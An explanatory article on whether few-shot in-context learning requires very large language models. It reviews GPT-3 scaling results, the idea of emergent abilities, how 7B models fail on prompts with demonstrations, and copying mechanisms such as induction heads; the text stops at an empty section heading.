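# Does few-shot in-context learning require a very large language model?

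## What does it mean to learn from examples in a prompt?

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. To write a sentence, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text. It calculates the probabilities using constants called parameters, or weights. In training, the model predicts the next token over and over across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the parameters a little in the direction that would have made the true tokens more probable. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. Models of that size are appealing largely because they run on one good graphics card.

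A model that has had only this kind of training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore usually train the model further on requests paired with good responses. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants.

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. It can describe a task, demonstrate it, or both. Zero-shot prompting gives only a description, such as "Translate this sentence into French." Few-shot prompting adds a few demonstrations, each an input with its correct output, and ends with a new input for the model to complete. Doing a task from information in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Because the weights don't change, the model can't use the demonstrations in a later prompt unless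 that prompt includes them again. Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, changes the weights and typically takes thousands of labelled examples.

### Three records and a fourth line

Suppose an office keeps a list of people as plain lines of text and wants each line as a JSON record. JSON is a notation for data that almost any programming language can read. Curly braces enclose the record, and each field has a name in double quotes, a colon and a value. A few-shot prompt for the job could look like this:

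```
Ana Ruiz, 34, Lima => {"name": "Ana Ruiz", "age": 34, "city": "Lima"}
Tomas Berg, 51, Oslo => {"name": "Tomas Berg", "age": 51, "city": "Oslo"}
Mei Tan, 28, Penang => {"name": "Mei Tan", "age": 28, "city": "Penang"}
Omar Haddad, 45, Tunis =>
```

The right continuation is `{"name": "Omar Haddad", "age": 45, "city": "Tunis"}`. The prompt doesn't describe the task in words, so the model has to recognise it from the demonstrations. It also has to take the values from the fourth line and keep the format exactly, with quotation marks around the city but not the age. Output of this kind (structured output) goes to another program, and one stray character can make that program reject it.

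An output can meet some of these requirements and fail others. If the model returns Mei Tan's record a second time, the JSON is valid but describes the wrong person. "Omar Haddad is 45 and lives in Tunis" has the right values, but the program can't use it. A base model that gets the record right will often go on to invent a fifth person, since a list with four entries tends to have a fifth; ordinary software handles that by cutting the output at the line break. An instruction-tuned model may put a friendly sentence before the record. Counting all four outputs as failures to learn from examples lumps together quite different behaviors.

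A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab identifies four kinds of information in the demonstrations: what the inputs look like, what the outputs look like, how an output follows from its input, and the layout that joins them. In the office example, these are the comma-separated lines, the records, the rule that sends each value to its field, and the arrows and line breaks. According to the post, the model uses all four as evidence to infer which of the tasks implicit in its training text the prompt represents. This seems plausible for JSON, since web pages and code contain vast numbers of such records and the demonstrations only need to identify a familiar operation.

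A small change to the example removes that help. If the "age" field instead holds the person's age plus the number of letters in the city, Ana Ruiz gets 38 and Mei Tan gets 34. Presumably no document in the training text follows this rule, so the model can find it only in the demonstrations. Using demonstrations to identify a task already known from training is called task recognition, and using them to learn a rule that training did not supply is called task learning. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a sentence like "small models cannot learn from examples" is ambiguous.

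### A second meaning of the term

Some researchers also use "in-context learning" more broadly, to mean the drop in a model's prediction error as it reads further into a long text. Two chapters into a novel, for example, a model gives a high probability to the heroine's surname as soon as her first name appears, even if she never appears in its training text. Researchers measure the drop by comparing the average error late in a long passage with the error near its beginning. Research on how models work internally often relies on this measure, including work on induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

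This measure involves no task and no demonstrations. A model may predict text more accurately as it moves down a page and still return Mei Tan's record when asked for Omar Haddad's. If anything, a general tendency to raise the probability of text that has already appeared would make that mistake more likely. So evidence that small models have in-context learning, in the sense of falling prediction error, does not settle whether they can do a task from demonstrations, which is what the dispute over 7B models is about.

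### Where the size claim comes from

The idea that only very large models can learn from examples in a prompt goes back to GPT-3. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and could do some tasks from a prompt alone, but mostly badly. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it got 4%. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether scale alone would help. They trained eight base models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and named the largest GPT-3. All eight had essentially the same design, drew on the same mixture of text, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Size was nearly the only thing that varied, so the experiment isolates its effect but doesn't show how changes to the design, data or amount of training would affect smaller models.

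They then gave every model the same tests zero-shot, one-shot (a single demonstration) and few-shot. Few-shot usually meant 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit within the 2,048-token prompt limit. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the tests. SuperGLUE is a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, each given 32 demonstrations. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model must answer from its weights. It was given 64 demonstrations, and the addition problems were given 50.

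| Test | Model size | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 6.7B | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| | 13B | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| | 175B | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| TriviaQA | 6.7B | 38.7 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| | 13B | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| | 175B | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 6.7B | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| | 13B | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| | 175B | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

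The 175B model scores highest on all three tests, but the demonstrations also helped the 6.7B model on each of them, most on SuperGLUE (11 points) and TriviaQA (13 points). On TriviaQA the 175B model gained only 7 points from its demonstrations. It leads there mainly because it starts 26 points ahead with no demonstrations, presumably because a larger model stores more facts. The demonstrations narrow that gap to 20 points. Brown and colleagues observed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores "often grows" with size, which holds for SuperGLUE but not for TriviaQA.

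Accuracy on arithmetic seems to rise much more abruptly with model size. Brown and colleagues point to a jump in few-shot accuracy between 13B and 175B parameters, but they tested no model in between, so the results don't show where it happens. With one demonstration, much of the rise comes earlier, from 19.6% at 6.7B to 73.0% at 13B. Oddly, accuracy at both of those sizes was lower with fifty demonstrations than with one. If where the jump happens depends on the number of demonstrations in the prompt, then model size alone does not determine it.

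Two further tests from the same experiments suggest different answers about model size. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. A plain language model cannot tell that the next word should end the passage, so it spreads its probability over other continuations. Brown and colleagues therefore recast the task as filling in a blank and showed solved examples. This raised the 6.7B model's accuracy from 70.3% to 79.1%, nearly the same gain as at 175B (76.2% to 86.4%), though the smallest model lost about 20 points. Demonstrations that convey the form of an answer seem to work well already at around 7B. The other test inserted punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. Brown and colleagues chose it because such strings are unlikely to appear in training text. With 100 demonstrations, the 6.7B model scored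 11.0%, the 13B model 27.3% and the 175B model 67.2%. Without demonstrations, the 175B model scored only 8.3%. These results are among the paper's strongest evidence that learning a new rule from examples takes a very large model.

Small models can also benefit from examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues' 1.3B model, about the size of GPT-2, went from 19.7 to 32.1 on TriviaQA when given demonstrations. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, oversimplified this when it compared GPT-3 with the hundredfold smaller GPT-2 and called the ability to do tasks from few or no examples "mostly absent" in the smaller model. Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) more carefully said that few-shot scores rise faster with model size than zero-shot scores do. This matches the average over the 42 benchmarks that Brown and colleagues pooled, and it doesn't imply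 a minimum size for few-shot learning.

### Emergence

Two years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave this threshold a name. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For few-shot prompting, this means that performance is no better than random guessing up to some scale and well above random beyond it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability. If learning from examples is emergent in this sense, we can't infer from a failed experiment at 7B parameters what would happen at 175B.

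The word "emergent" has a looser meaning elsewhere in science. In *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) describes an emergent property as one that the whole has but its parts lack. McKenzie considers it unestablished whether such a property must also be unpredictable or involve sudden change. An ability that grows smoothly with model size could be emergent in McKenzie's sense but would fail Wei and colleagues' test.

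Wei and colleagues gathered from earlier work the model sizes at which abilities first appeared. Three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 13 billion (13B) parameters in the GPT-3 family. Success on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects from history to law, appeared at 175B in GPT-3 but at 70B in DeepMind's Chinchilla. Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, needed 540B, the size of Google's PaLM. GPT-3 had scored at chance on this task, and Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right. PaLM has the same left-to-right design, so their suspicion turned out to be wrong, and in this case a larger model was enough.

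Each threshold marks the size at which a model's score on a particular task first rises above baseline, which can be far from competence. Brown and colleagues' 13B model got fewer than one in ten three-digit sums right, though 13B is the size listed for that task. The few-shot entries in the list run from 7.1B, for classifying toxic comments, up to 540B. This range shows that some tasks are harder than others, but it doesn't identify a size at which models become able to learn from examples in general. Saying that a task emerges at 175B under few-shot prompting is therefore a much narrower claim than saying that few-shot learning emerges at 175B.

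Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data may lower it. In one of their own examples, fine-tuning on instructions hurt models of 8B parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100B, but another team soon obtained the same behaviour by fine-tuning smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, though they doubt that this explains every case, and the point has been disputed since.

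### The claim in 2026

Recent textbooks still tie in-context learning to model size, but they disagree about the size required. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that it "only emerges when the model is large enough", originally at around 100 billion parameters. Two earlier chapters of the book put the threshold "beyond hundreds of billions", which GPT-3, with 175 billion, might not meet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at about one billion, a hundredth of the 100 billion figure, and describes steady improvement from there, with smaller models memorising the examples but struggling to apply them to new inputs. A 7B model would therefore be well above the second book's threshold but far too small by the first book's estimates.

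van Duijn and colleagues add a remark that matters more than the number: as methods improve, "this boundary keeps shrinking." If the boundary moves while the number of parameters stays put, then something other than the number of parameters is doing part of the work. An obvious candidate is the quantity of text. Each of the GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens. The developers of SmolLM3, a recent open model with three billion parameters, used 11.2 trillion by van Duijn and colleagues' account, some 37 times as many. Brown and colleagues' 6.7B scores are evidence about a model of that size trained on 2020's diet, and a 7B model from 2026 may be a rather different object.

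When a 7B model returns the wrong record for Omar Haddad, there are three possible explanations. The model may be too small to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new input, in which case only a much larger model will do. It may have been trained on too little text or the wrong kind, or had poor instruction tuning, in which case a model of the same size with better training would return the right record. Or it may already be able to do the task but fail because of the prompt's wording, layout or choice of demonstrations, in which case the same weights would succeed with a different prompt. All three can be true of the same model on different tasks. Experiments can tell them apart by changing model size, training or prompt format while holding the other two fixed.

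## How do seven-billion-parameter models fail when prompted with examples?

Published reports of failure in 7B models mix at least five kinds of error, which are worth separating before asking why a model gets Omar Haddad's record wrong.

| Failure | What the model returns for `Omar Haddad, 45, Tunis` | Does it load as JSON? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | `Omar Haddad is 45 and lives in Tunis.` | No |
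| Echoing | `Omar Haddad, 45, Tunis` | No |
| Demonstration copying | `{"name": "Mei Tan", "age": 28, "city": "Penang"}` | Yes |
| Running on | The right record, then `Lena Koch, 39, Graz => {"name": "Lena Koch"` and so on | Only if software cuts it at the line break |
| Right format, wrong content | `{"name": "Omar Haddad", "age": 28, "city": "Tunis"}` | Yes |

Invalid format includes empty output, and echoing can mean returning the whole prompt, not just the last line. A program that expects JSON will stop at either of these, which exposes the error. But it will load a duplicate of Mei Tan's record, or Omar's record with Mei's age, because both are valid JSON, and the error will go unnoticed until a person reads the file.

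Most published tests require simpler output than JSON, such as a single letter, the word "True" or "False", or a sentence in another language, but the same kinds of failure occur. For example, if the answer must be A or B, any other reply has an invalid format.

### Replies in no usable form

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) states explicitly in an appendix that small open models lack in-context learning. The paper introduced H-TEST, a set of ten tasks about how words look or sound. Each prompt shows 25 short strings labelled A and 25 labelled B, then a new string to label, without stating the rule. In one task, the A strings end in a punctuation mark ("Penguin with precision River?") and the B strings have it in the middle. The prompt ends by asking for a one-letter answer, and the software cuts the reply off after five tokens.

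Lee and Lim tried LLaMA 7B, Mistral, Mixtral and LLaVA, a model that also takes images, and found that they almost never replied with A or B. They called the replies gibberish, attributed them to a lack of in-context learning ability and dropped the models from the analysis. They also report that, with 50 demonstrations, the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Mixtral failed to understand the task in more than 70% of the test cases.

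Mixtral 8x7B is poor evidence for a claim about small models. Despite its name, it has about 47 billion parameters, of which it uses about 13 billion for any one token. Another of Lee and Lim's models, Nous Hermes Yi 34B, averaged 30.7% on the ten tasks and scored 4% on the one about palindromes. Guessing gives 50%. A score of 4% therefore means either that the model found the rule but swapped the labels, which seems unlikely on so many tasks at once, or that it seldom gave a letter at all. So failure to reply in the right form was not limited to 7B models.

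The models that did reply with a letter mostly did no better than guessing. Lee and Lim tested six models through commercial services. With 50 demonstrations, five of them, including GPT-3.5, averaged between 45% and 52%, and the sixth, Claude 2, reached about 60%. Going from 4 to 50 demonstrations made little difference on average, and Llama 2 scored lower at 70B (44.8%) than at 13B (49.2%). Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, tested in June 2024, reached about 75%. The rules aren't obscure to people, since four students each worked out all ten, one of them from four examples per task.

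On H-TEST, Mistral 7B gave no letter, and GPT-3.5 gave a letter that was right about half the time. Neither had picked up the rule. If failing this test shows that a model lacks in-context learning, then GPT-3.5 lacks it too, so the result can't support a claim about 7B models in particular.

Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, give much better counts of unusable replies. They wrote 742 yes/no questions about difficult science, 232 of them about unsolved problems. For open models, the prompt contained four demonstrations, and the permitted answers were A for yes, B for no and C for "I do not know". The model could produce up to three tokens. Bajpai and colleagues counted a reply as invalid if they could not read one of the three letters from it. The table shows the share of invalid replies when the model always chose its most probable token.

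| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 15.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct v0.1 | not tested | 69.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct v0.2 | not tested | 8.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | not tested | 3.4% |

The ability to answer in the requested form is unlikely to appear at some size between 7B and 13B parameters, although the base versions of Llama 2 at those two sizes would suggest this on their own. Elsewhere in the table, the tuned Llama 2 7B gives a usable letter 85% of the time, and two successive releases of Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model differ by 60 percentage points. The 70B base version of Llama 2 also does worse than the 13B one.

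The 100% invalid rate for Llama 2 7B can't be exact, because Bajpai and colleagues also report that the model answered 2.1% of questions correctly. When they ran each question ten more times, sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the invalid share fell to 56%. So the model often gave a substantial probability to one of the letters, but some other token was nearly always more likely.

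### The same model under two prompts

A third test includes several of the same models and gives very different results. In *SylloBio-NLI*, Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) generated short logical arguments about genes. For example, the premises might be that every member of one biological pathway belongs to a larger pathway and that a certain gene belongs to the smaller one. The model had to reply with one word, "True" or "False", depending on whether the conclusion followed. The few-shot prompt had four demonstrations. The test set was balanced, so random guessing would get about half the answers right.

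| Model | Type | Usable replies, zero-shot | Usable replies, few-shot | Correct, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Base | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Instruction-tuned | 90% | 76% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | Base | 1% | 68% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | Base | 79% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B-it | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 97% | 63% |
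| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B trained further on medical papers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 63% | 91% | 61% |

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was the most reliable open model under Bajpai and colleagues' prompt, with one invalid reply in a thousand, but here 99% of its few-shot replies were unusable. It tended to open with a cheerful remark about a nice logical puzzle and then work through the argument step by step, although the prompt asked for a single word and showed four replies in the right form. The demonstrations seem to have made this worse, since 14% of its replies were usable without them. An invalid-answer rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and quoting it as a property of the model alone can be badly misleading.

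Without demonstrations, 97% of the outputs from the base version of Llama 3 8B were empty. With four demonstrations, about two thirds of its replies were a plain "True" or "False", so it learned the form of the answer from the examples. BioMistral, the only model in the test with specialist medical training, returned nothing with or without demonstrations.

### Echoing the input

In this test, Wysocka and colleagues found that Mistral 7B v0.1, a base model, repeated the prompt in 88% of zero-shot cases and 69% of few-shot cases. All the other outputs were empty, so the model gave no usable answers with or without demonstrations. When they also included prompts with up to five irrelevant premises, 83% of the few-shot outputs were blank.

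Gemma 7B is a base model of the same nominal size as Mistral 7B v0.1. Given the same four demonstrations, it gave a usable reply every time, so whatever made Mistral repeat its prompt is not common to all base models of this size.

Echoing also occurs without demonstrations. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to rewrite sentences in a different style, zero-shot. When the task was to make polite text impolite, 34% of the outputs were identical to the input. A separate classifier judged only 14.8% of the rewrites in this direction successful, compared with 79.5% in the opposite direction. Success rates for formality were similarly uneven, at 80.0% for making informal text formal and 11.2% for the reverse. The model can evidently rewrite sentences, but it often leaves them unchanged, or nearly so, when asked for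 ruder or more casual language. A tester who tried only that direction could easily conclude that an 8B model cannot follow rewriting instructions at all.

In translation, echoing produces output in the wrong language. Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on translation requests. Without demonstrations, the fine-tuned model returned a sentence from a customer-service chat, "May I take your order number please?", unchanged instead of translating it into German. With five demonstrations, it produced a slightly ungrammatical German sentence with the right meaning. The same happened when a request in English asked for an English sentence to be translated into Portuguese.

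Larger models also write in the wrong language. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) found that Llama 2 13B translated reasonably into English but often used the wrong language when translating out of it. One demonstration mostly fixed this, as did writing the request in the target language. *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2024) found that the base version of Mixtral 8x7B sometimes returned nothing or used the wrong language. When the target was French, a single demonstration, even one picked at random, was enough to get a French sentence every time. For Swahili and Wolof, a language of Senegal, more demonstrations made the problem rarer but did not remove it. Mixtral was presumably trained on far less text in those two languages than in French.

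### Copying a demonstration and running on

Returning Mei Tan's record is probably the failure people most associate with small models, but there are few good counts of it. The closest thing to one in translation comes from Alves and colleagues, who compared their fine-tuned models' translations of the same sentences with and without five demonstrations. They looked for collapses, in which the zero-shot translation scored above 30 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, and the five-shot one scored below 3. The model could therefore translate these sentences well enough without the examples.

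At 7B, collapses made up 0.12% of cases on general text, 1.8% on customer-service chats and 2.7% on legal text. At 13B the rates were lower, at most 0.51%. Alves and colleagues read the bad outputs and found that a common type copied either the source sentence or one of the examples from the prompt. In one case, the source sentence was about racist abuse of Chinese and other Asian people in Britain and the United States. The model's zero-shot Portuguese translation was fine, but with five examples it returned a fluent Portuguese sentence about extended school holidays in Turkmenistan, which looks very much like a copy of one of the examples.

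Copying was only one of several types of collapse, so its rate in this test must be below 2.7%. That figure excludes milder errors, such as a translation that borrows one phrase from an example, and it applies to models whose fine-tuning data contained no demonstrations. When Alves and colleagues mixed few-shot prompts into the fine-tuning data, collapses fell to 0.23% or less at 7B, and the models no longer copied from the prompt. These results don't carry over directly to short, similar-looking records like those in the office example, where copying may well be more common.

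A much more ordinary failure is to keep writing after the answer. Alves and colleagues gave the base LLaMA 7B an English sentence about formerly diabetic mice. It translated the sentence correctly into Portuguese, then left a blank line and repeated the request and the translation until it reached the length limit. As with the invented fifth person in the office list, cutting the output at the first line break removes the excess. The fine-tuned models stopped on their own.

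The text before the line break shows how much the demonstrations helped this base model. With five demonstrations, LLaMA 7B's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better, rose from 71.6 to 82.7 on English to German and from 57.6 to 83.4 on English to Russian. On German to English it rose only from 87.2 to 88.1, since the model already translated well into English without demonstrations. A tester who compared the whole output with the reference translation would have marked the mouse sentence wrong, but software that cut the output at the line break would have marked it right.

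### The right form with the wrong answer

A seven-billion-parameter model can reply in the right format but give nearly the same answer every time. In the gene test, the base version of Gemma 7B gave a valid "True" or "False" to every few-shot prompt and got 60% right. It replied "True" to every conclusion that followed from its premises, but only 55% of its "True" replies were correct. On a balanced test, these figures imply that it replied "True" about nine times in ten. Wysocka and colleagues also gave it pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the conclusion stated something or its opposite. The reply changed as it should in only 19% of pairs.

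In the same paper, few-shot prompting raised Llama 3 8B's F1 by an average of 43 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the model starting to answer at all. F1 combines how many true conclusions a model catches with how often its "True" replies are correct. About half of the model's usable few-shot replies were correct, which is what random guessing would give. The examples taught it the form of the answer, but there is little sign that they taught it to judge the arguments.

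Large models fail in this way too. In Bajpai and colleagues' science questions, the right answer to every unsolved problem was C, "I do not know", and two of the four demonstrations also had C as their answer. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B answered C on 0.4% of the unsolved problems. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B never did, although 98% of its replies were valid. GPT-4 Turbo answered C on 43%.

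### Which models these were

Some of the most severe failures came from base models. Mistral 7B v0.1 repeated its prompt, for example, and Llama 2 7B gave almost no valid answer letters. Instruction-tuned models of the same size usually gave a larger share of usable replies, but some still failed often. The first Mistral 7B Instruct gave invalid answers to 69% of the science questions, and the tuned Llama 3 8B almost never followed the one-word format in the gene test.

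The models near 7B in these tests all came out between February 2023 and April 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Mistral released version 0.3 of its 7B model in May 2024. Meta followed LLaMA with Llama 2, Llama 3 and, in July 2024, Llama 3.1, which also has an 8B version. Google replaced Gemma 7B with the 9B version of Gemma 2 in June 2024 and with Gemma 3 in 2025.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms, which are similar to the arguments in the gene test but not about genes. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, including GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. Five scored below 70%, including Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which was barely above chance at 51.9%. The paper concludes that such reasoning depends more on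 architecture and training methods than on scale. That may be right, but the models differ in size, design and training all at once, so ranking them can't separate their effects.

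## Why do models copy an example instead of applying it?

A model that returns Mei Tan's record when asked for Omar Haddad's still produces valid JSON with the right fields, so the demonstrations affected its output. Copying is one of the first things a language model learns, and it is usually a good way to predict text. Even the right answer to the office prompt is mostly copied text, taken from the fourth line instead of the third.

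### Induction heads

Nearly all the models in the tests above are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads. For every token, an attention head gives weights to the tokens up to that point and passes on information from those with large weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) showed how two heads in different layers can work together to copy a pattern.

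When a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token some information about the token before it. If each word is one token, "Dursley" now carries the information that it came after "Mrs". The induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with this information at every earlier position, finds a match at "Dursley" and gives that position most of its attention. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that knowledge of language doesn't help it predict the repeated tokens.

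*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text, or somewhat earlier in the smallest models. For a large model, that is the first one or two percent of training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that these heads form more slowly when the training passages are longer.

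In the same short period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The drop grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the models now gave the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in the 13B model. Larger models predict better overall, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens.

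This drop doesn't measure learning from demonstrations, but it makes it very unlikely that 7B models fail because they lack a mechanism for reusing what is in the prompt, since models hundreds of times smaller have one. The contribution of induction heads in large models is less certain. When Olsson and colleagues removed the heads from small models, most of the drop in prediction error disappeared, but they did not run this experiment on their full-scale models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

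Induction heads also cause mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the heads formed. Afterwards the model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared in the text, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A model that gives Mei Tan's name in Omar Haddad's record makes the same kind of error.

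Some induction heads match more loosely. In the 13B model, Olsson and colleagues found one that helped with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, even when the words were different. So copying can produce a correct answer to a new input if the head attends to the right example and that example contains the answer.

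### Repetition raises the probability of more repetition

A model is more likely to copy a pattern that occurs several times in a prompt than one that occurs once. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" and measured the probability that LLaMA 7B would put "A" after the next "Answer is". The probability rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They found the same effect, which they call self-reinforcement, in every size they tried of LLaMA (7 to 65 billion parameters) and OPT (125 million to 30 billion). Even sequences of random words became very probable after ten repetitions.

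Models can start copying even when only part of a sentence repeats. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random sentence fixed and replaced the others with new random tokens in each repetition. After several repetitions, the probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were next to each other, and to about 0.2 if other tokens stood between them. Models probably learn this from ordinary text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again, so a model that minimises its prediction error should learn to expect repeats.

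Larger models responded more strongly to repeated patterns, especially for separated tokens. This counts against the idea that small models copy because they have a stronger tendency to repeat. In the translation tests described earlier, collapses into copying and similar errors were rarer at 13B than at 7B. If both findings hold, something else in larger models must be counteracting the tendency to copy.

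Self-reinforcement also helps a model keep to a format. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA 65B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced the text of the questions and options in the demonstrations with random tokens. The model was still as likely to reply with a letter from A to D. Changing the option letters and the word "Answer:" in the demonstrations made such a reply much less likely. This could explain why the base version of Llama 3 8B learned to reply "True" or "False" in the gene test but did no better than guessing, since the demonstrations repeat the form of a reply but not the reasoning behind it.

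Repeating one answer in the demonstrations can distort the results. With five balanced demonstrations, accuracy was 60% on MMLU questions whose correct answer was D and 64% on the others. When the answer to all five demonstrations was D, accuracy rose to 77% on the D questions and fell to 58% on the others. In another test, LLaMA 65B saw the sentence "Circulation revenue has increased by 5% in Finland" three times with the label "True", for positive sentiment, and then gave "True" for a sentence saying that revenue had decreased. With four different demonstrations, it got this sentence right. A 65B model can therefore copy the answer from a similar demonstration even when one word changes the meaning.

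Repetition after an ordinary sentence may have a different cause. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had models from the Pythia family continue them, always taking the most probable token. 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. They then prompted the model with each looping phrase written twice. The output was the same in both conditions, but after the human-written text the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start, whereas after the doubled phrase the probability began low and climbed.

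In Pythia 1.4B, some attention heads contributed to the repetition in both conditions. After the human sentence, many heads each added a little to the repetition and none strongly suppressed it. After the doubled phrase, a few heads promoted the repetition, and others suppressed it more strongly with each cycle. Mahaut and Franzon's doubled phrases are not demonstrations of a task, so this is indirect evidence about few-shot prompts. But it suggests that Mistral 7B v0.1, which repeated its prompt with or without demonstrations, may have been falling into an ordinary repetition loop, and that copying one particular demonstration is a separate problem.

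### Switching off the neurons behind copying

If a small set of components causes copying, removing them should show whether the model could otherwise give a better answer. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) tried this in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*. They count a wrong answer as a copying error if it matches the answer to one of the demonstrations. Their main example is a vowel-counting prompt that gives 2 for New York and 1 for Lyon and asks about Florida. The right answer is 3, so 2 or 1 would be a copying error.

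Ali and colleagues used vowel-counting prompts that led to copying errors to estimate how much each neuron, a single unit inside the network, pushed the model towards the copied answer instead of the right one. They set the weights of the neurons that did this most to zero. These were between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer, and the researchers used further vowel-counting prompts to choose the layer and the percentage. They then tested the altered models on 18 other tasks. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy. Mamba is a family of models with a different design from transformers.

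| Model | Task | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Lower case to upper case | 1 | 24% | 53% |
| GPT-2 Small | Next letter of the alphabet | 2 | 17% | 55% |
| OPT 1.3B | Upper case to lower case | 2 | 24% | 83% |
| OPT 2.7B | Present tense to past tense | 2 | 49% | 65% |
| OPT 2.7B | Person to native language | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| BLOOM 560M | Person to religion | 4 | 63% | 61% |
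| Mamba 130M | Lower case to upper case | 1 | 9% | 73% |

The gains are largest for simple operations with one or two demonstrations. They mostly shrink as the prompt gets longer, because the unaltered models improve too. For example, the unaltered GPT-2 Small converts letters to upper case perfectly with three demonstrations. Tasks that depend on stored facts gain little, and a few scores fall slightly. Setting the same share of randomly chosen neurons to zero mostly made no difference or slightly lowered scores. The method also raised the scores of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on classifying sentiment and counting objects.

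Ali and colleagues found that most of the errors three small models made on the three tasks they examined were copying errors. Their definition works well for plurals or capital letters but is much less informative for classification. When a task has two labels and the demonstrations include both, every wrong label counts as a copying error because it appears in the demonstrations, whatever caused it.

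Most of these models were small, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they improved most on tasks they could already do. The change from "cat" to "cats" is common in training text, so suppressing the copied answer lets the model produce the familiar one. Removing the neurons helps with task recognition, but these results don't show that a model can apply a rule it has never seen.

### A test that separates copying from composing

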